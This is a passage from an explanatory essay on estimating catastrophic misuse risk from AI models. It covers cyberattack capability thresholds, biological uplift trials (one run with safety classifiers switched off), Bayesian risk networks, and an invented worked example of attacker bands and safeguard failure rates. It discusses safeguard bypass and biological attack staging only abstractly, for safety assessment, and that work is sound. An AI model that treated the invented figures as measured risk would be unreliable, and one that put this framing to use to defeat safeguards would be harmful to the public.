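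A model crosses the proposed threshold for cyberattacks, which does not depend on the dollar figures, by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. In the results the paper lists, no model from before 2026 completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. With only ten attempts, two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

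### Why biology gets no number

For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If four hands-on stages each had a 10 percent chance (an invented figure), an attacker would get through all four only once in 10,000 attempts. An AI model that raised the chance of good planning from 50 to 100 percent would double the overall chance of success, but that chance would still be at most 1 in 10,000.

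The hands-on stages may protect less than this suggests. An attacker who can try three independent routes through a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 27 percent chance of completing it. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also make hands-on work easier.

The paper gives no numbers for biology because there are no modern cases of successful, sophisticated biological attacks to count. Analysts can compare a cybercrime estimate with breach reports and police records, but N, P and h for biology are all guesses about events that have not happened, so nobody can check their product against past attacks.

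Several groups have asked experts to judge parts of the problem. RAND compared attack plans written with and without language models and found no significant difference in how workable they were. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of two. Experts then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

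In a survey that drew on interviews with 130 experts, about 76 percent were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology. That figure measures how widespread the concern is, so it can't be used as a rate in the formula. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, nobody has yet published a set of expert estimates that covers every stage separately, starts from a stated baseline without AI, and has support across companies. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on the problem for the European Union.

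Declining to invent a number is reasonable, but the risk is still unknown and may not be low. A developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

### Combining expert opinion with data

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a 22-person workshop where participants noted that few experts understand both biological weapons and current AI. Some suggested using forecasters with good records on other questions, though nobody knows whether their skill carries over to such technical ones. Others wanted to use language models as simulated experts, which would be much cheaper. Some early studies found that simulated estimates closely matched human ones, but both could be wrong, and using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is somewhat circular.

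In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose combining expert opinion with data in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states and arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of all the variables connected to it. Jackson and colleagues prefer this to a yes-or-no capability threshold, under which a model just below the line counts as safe and there is no way to see the risk approaching the line.

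One way to weigh an expert's opinion is to treat it as a certain amount of data. Suppose an expert thinks that 5 percent of attempts will get past a safeguard, and is about as confident as someone who had watched 20 attempts and seen one succeed. If a red team then makes 30 comparable attempts and six succeed, the combined estimate is seven successes in 50, or 14 percent. As tests accumulate, the expert's guess matters less. (These numbers are invented.)

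The study's example is phishing, for which there is plenty of evidence. In one experiment, an automated system that researched its targets got 54 percent of them to click. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12 percent. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't show how many attackers used AI. The study sketches a network and lists evidence for it but doesn't calculate a final risk.

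Networks also become hard to fill in. If one variable depends on five others, each with four states, somebody has to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### A trial with 153 novices

There is now direct evidence for one part of the biological calculation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests,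 so the trial resembled a situation in which that safeguard had failed.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks modelled a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five without them (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most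 helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models let people with limited training match or beat experts on tasks done on a computer. This is compatible with the trial's result, because the trial took place at a laboratory bench. Using a good score on computer tasks as the probability of success in a laboratory will probably overestimate the risk from novices.

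The trial is nevertheless a weak basis for reassurance about current models. It tested models from mid-2025, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Participants had eight weeks and a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker might have more time and worse equipment. They were also novices, so the result is not evidence about trained scientists. A safety case could use the result for novices with models of that generation, but a developer would need new trials to extend it to later models.

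### A worked example

All numbers in the following example are invented. Attackers fall into three bands by effort, such as a few days for one person, several months for a small group, and a year or more for a well-funded team. The expected number of large-scale harms per year is the product of the first three columns.

| Effort | Attempts a year | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance of large harm after failure | Large harms a year | Share of risk |
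|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001 | 1% |
| Middle | 5 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.00025 | 17% |
| Top | 0.2 | 60% | 1% | 0.00120 | 82% |
| **Total** | | | | **0.00146** | **100%** |

The risk is about 1.5 in 1,000 a year. The top band accounts for 82 percent of it, although a team in that band makes an attempt only once every five years on average.

If the developer's safety case leaves out the top band, as one limited to novices would, the reported risk falls to 2.6 in 10,000. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, this shorter calculation would pass, while the full one would fail. The developer could get the passing result without falsifying anything. It may have good reasons to limit its claim to novices, but the figure it reports is then only the part of the model's risk that comes from novices.

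Counting safeguard failures would also mislead a developer about where to reduce risk. Halving the top band's failure rate lowers the total risk by 41 percent, while halving the middle band's lowers it by only 9 percent. But the safeguards fail about once every two years in total, and three-quarters of those failures involve the low and middle bands, so a developer that spent its money in proportion to its incident reports would put most of it there.

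The least certain input is the number of top-band attempts. Suppose experts give a 40 percent weight to 0.02 attempts a year, 40 percent to 0.2 and 20 percent to 2. Averaging the risk with these weights, as in a logic tree, gives about 3.2 in 1,000, twice the middle case. The highest estimate has a fifth of the weight but accounts for three-quarters of the mean. At the lowest estimate, the middle band contributes more risk than the top band, so the choice of which safeguard to improve first also depends on the rate of top-band attempts, which nobody has measured.

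### When capability grows

The table describes a single year. If top-band attempts double every year because better models attract more attackers, they will reach 1.6 a year after three years, and the total risk will be almost 1 in 100 a year. Over the four years, the chance of at least one large harm is about 1.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if the rate of attempts stays constant.

More capable models may change the other columns too. If attempts, the chance of failure and the chance of harm all rise by half in the top band, its risk becomes about 3.4 times as large. Analysts often vary one input at a time, which would miss this combined effect. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues described noted that most current risk models treat inputs as independent, although the abilities that help with different steps of an attack tend to improve together.

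The number of attempts could also stop depending on the number of attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that if AI agents run attacks on their own, the number of attacks may depend on what the agents can do. Counting terrorist groups or criminal gangs would then be of little help in estimating N.

A developer can deal with some of this by giving each estimate an expiry date. Workshop participants preferred to update estimates in response to events, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, rather than on a fixed schedule. But an event can go unnoticed, so it seems sensible to do both.

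### When there are few incidents

If the risk of a large harm is 1.46 in 1,000 a year, the chance of five years without one is 99 percent. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 93 percent, so five years without a large harm would barely help show which figure is right.

Attempts are more informative than disasters because they are more common. Under the three earlier estimates for the top band, if the developer can detect every such attempt and sees none for a year, the weight on two attempts a year drops from 20 percent to about 4 percent, and the mean risk falls from 3.2 to 1.3 in 1,000. If it can detect only one attempt in ten, a year with none detected lowers the mean risk only to 2.9 in 1,000, so better detection would improve the estimate as well as the protection.

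Researchers can also check parts of a calculation separately. The trial with novices tested one part, and red teams test another. No experiment can measure how many well-funded groups will try, and that number matters most in this example.

### When every copy has the same weakness

The table treats each attempt as a separate test of the safeguards. But an AI company's customers may all use copies of one model behind the same filters, so a method that works for one attacker can work for every attacker.

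Suppose someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely. The chance of failure becomes 100 percent in every row, and the risk rises to 17 in 1,000 a year, about 12 times the original figure. The low band now accounts for 59 percent of the risk, because skill no longer matters and low-effort attackers are so numerous. One month at that rate adds about as much risk as a normal year, and one week adds about a fifth as much.

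This probably overstates the immediate danger, because it assumes attackers succeed at once, whereas the novices in Clymer and colleagues' simulation need months. But it leaves out new attackers the published method attracts. A developer should therefore calculate the risk twice, once with working safeguards and once after a shared failure, and use the second result to decide how fast it has to respond.

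### Whether to publish the numbers

The numbers are so uncertain that publishing them could do harm. A figure such as 1.46 in 1,000 looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it and forget the guesses behind it. Workshop participants warned that a more detailed model can make this worse by giving a false sense of accuracy. They also suggested that many current calculations are lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A company could quote such a lower bound as proof of safety.

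Companies also have practical reasons to stay silent. Detailed failure rates would show attackers where the safeguards are weakest, and a company that admits to a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster may later have that estimate used against it in a lawsuit.

Without numbers, however, readers cannot tell which assumption to challenge. In the worked example, a critic who sees the table can ask why the developer expects only 0.2 top-band attempts a year. Publishing the inputs also makes it harder for a developer to quietly leave out the most dangerous attackers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* makes a related argument, that withholding its own worrying results would hide the danger from people who could prepare for it.

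A risk estimate can be useful even when its absolute value is unreliable. Two calculations whose totals differ tenfold may still show the same safeguard reducing risk the most. When the calculations also differ on which safeguard that is, as the three estimates for the top band do, the difference shows what to investigate next.

The case for publishing seems stronger, provided that the developer gives a range and names the attackers it has left out. It doesn't have to publish everything. Workshop participants favoured sharing the main findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of a risk model's structure for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before fixing it. That protection should not cover a company that knowingly reports a false number, or regulators would have no remedy if an AI developer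 committed a fraud like the one at Hamaoka.
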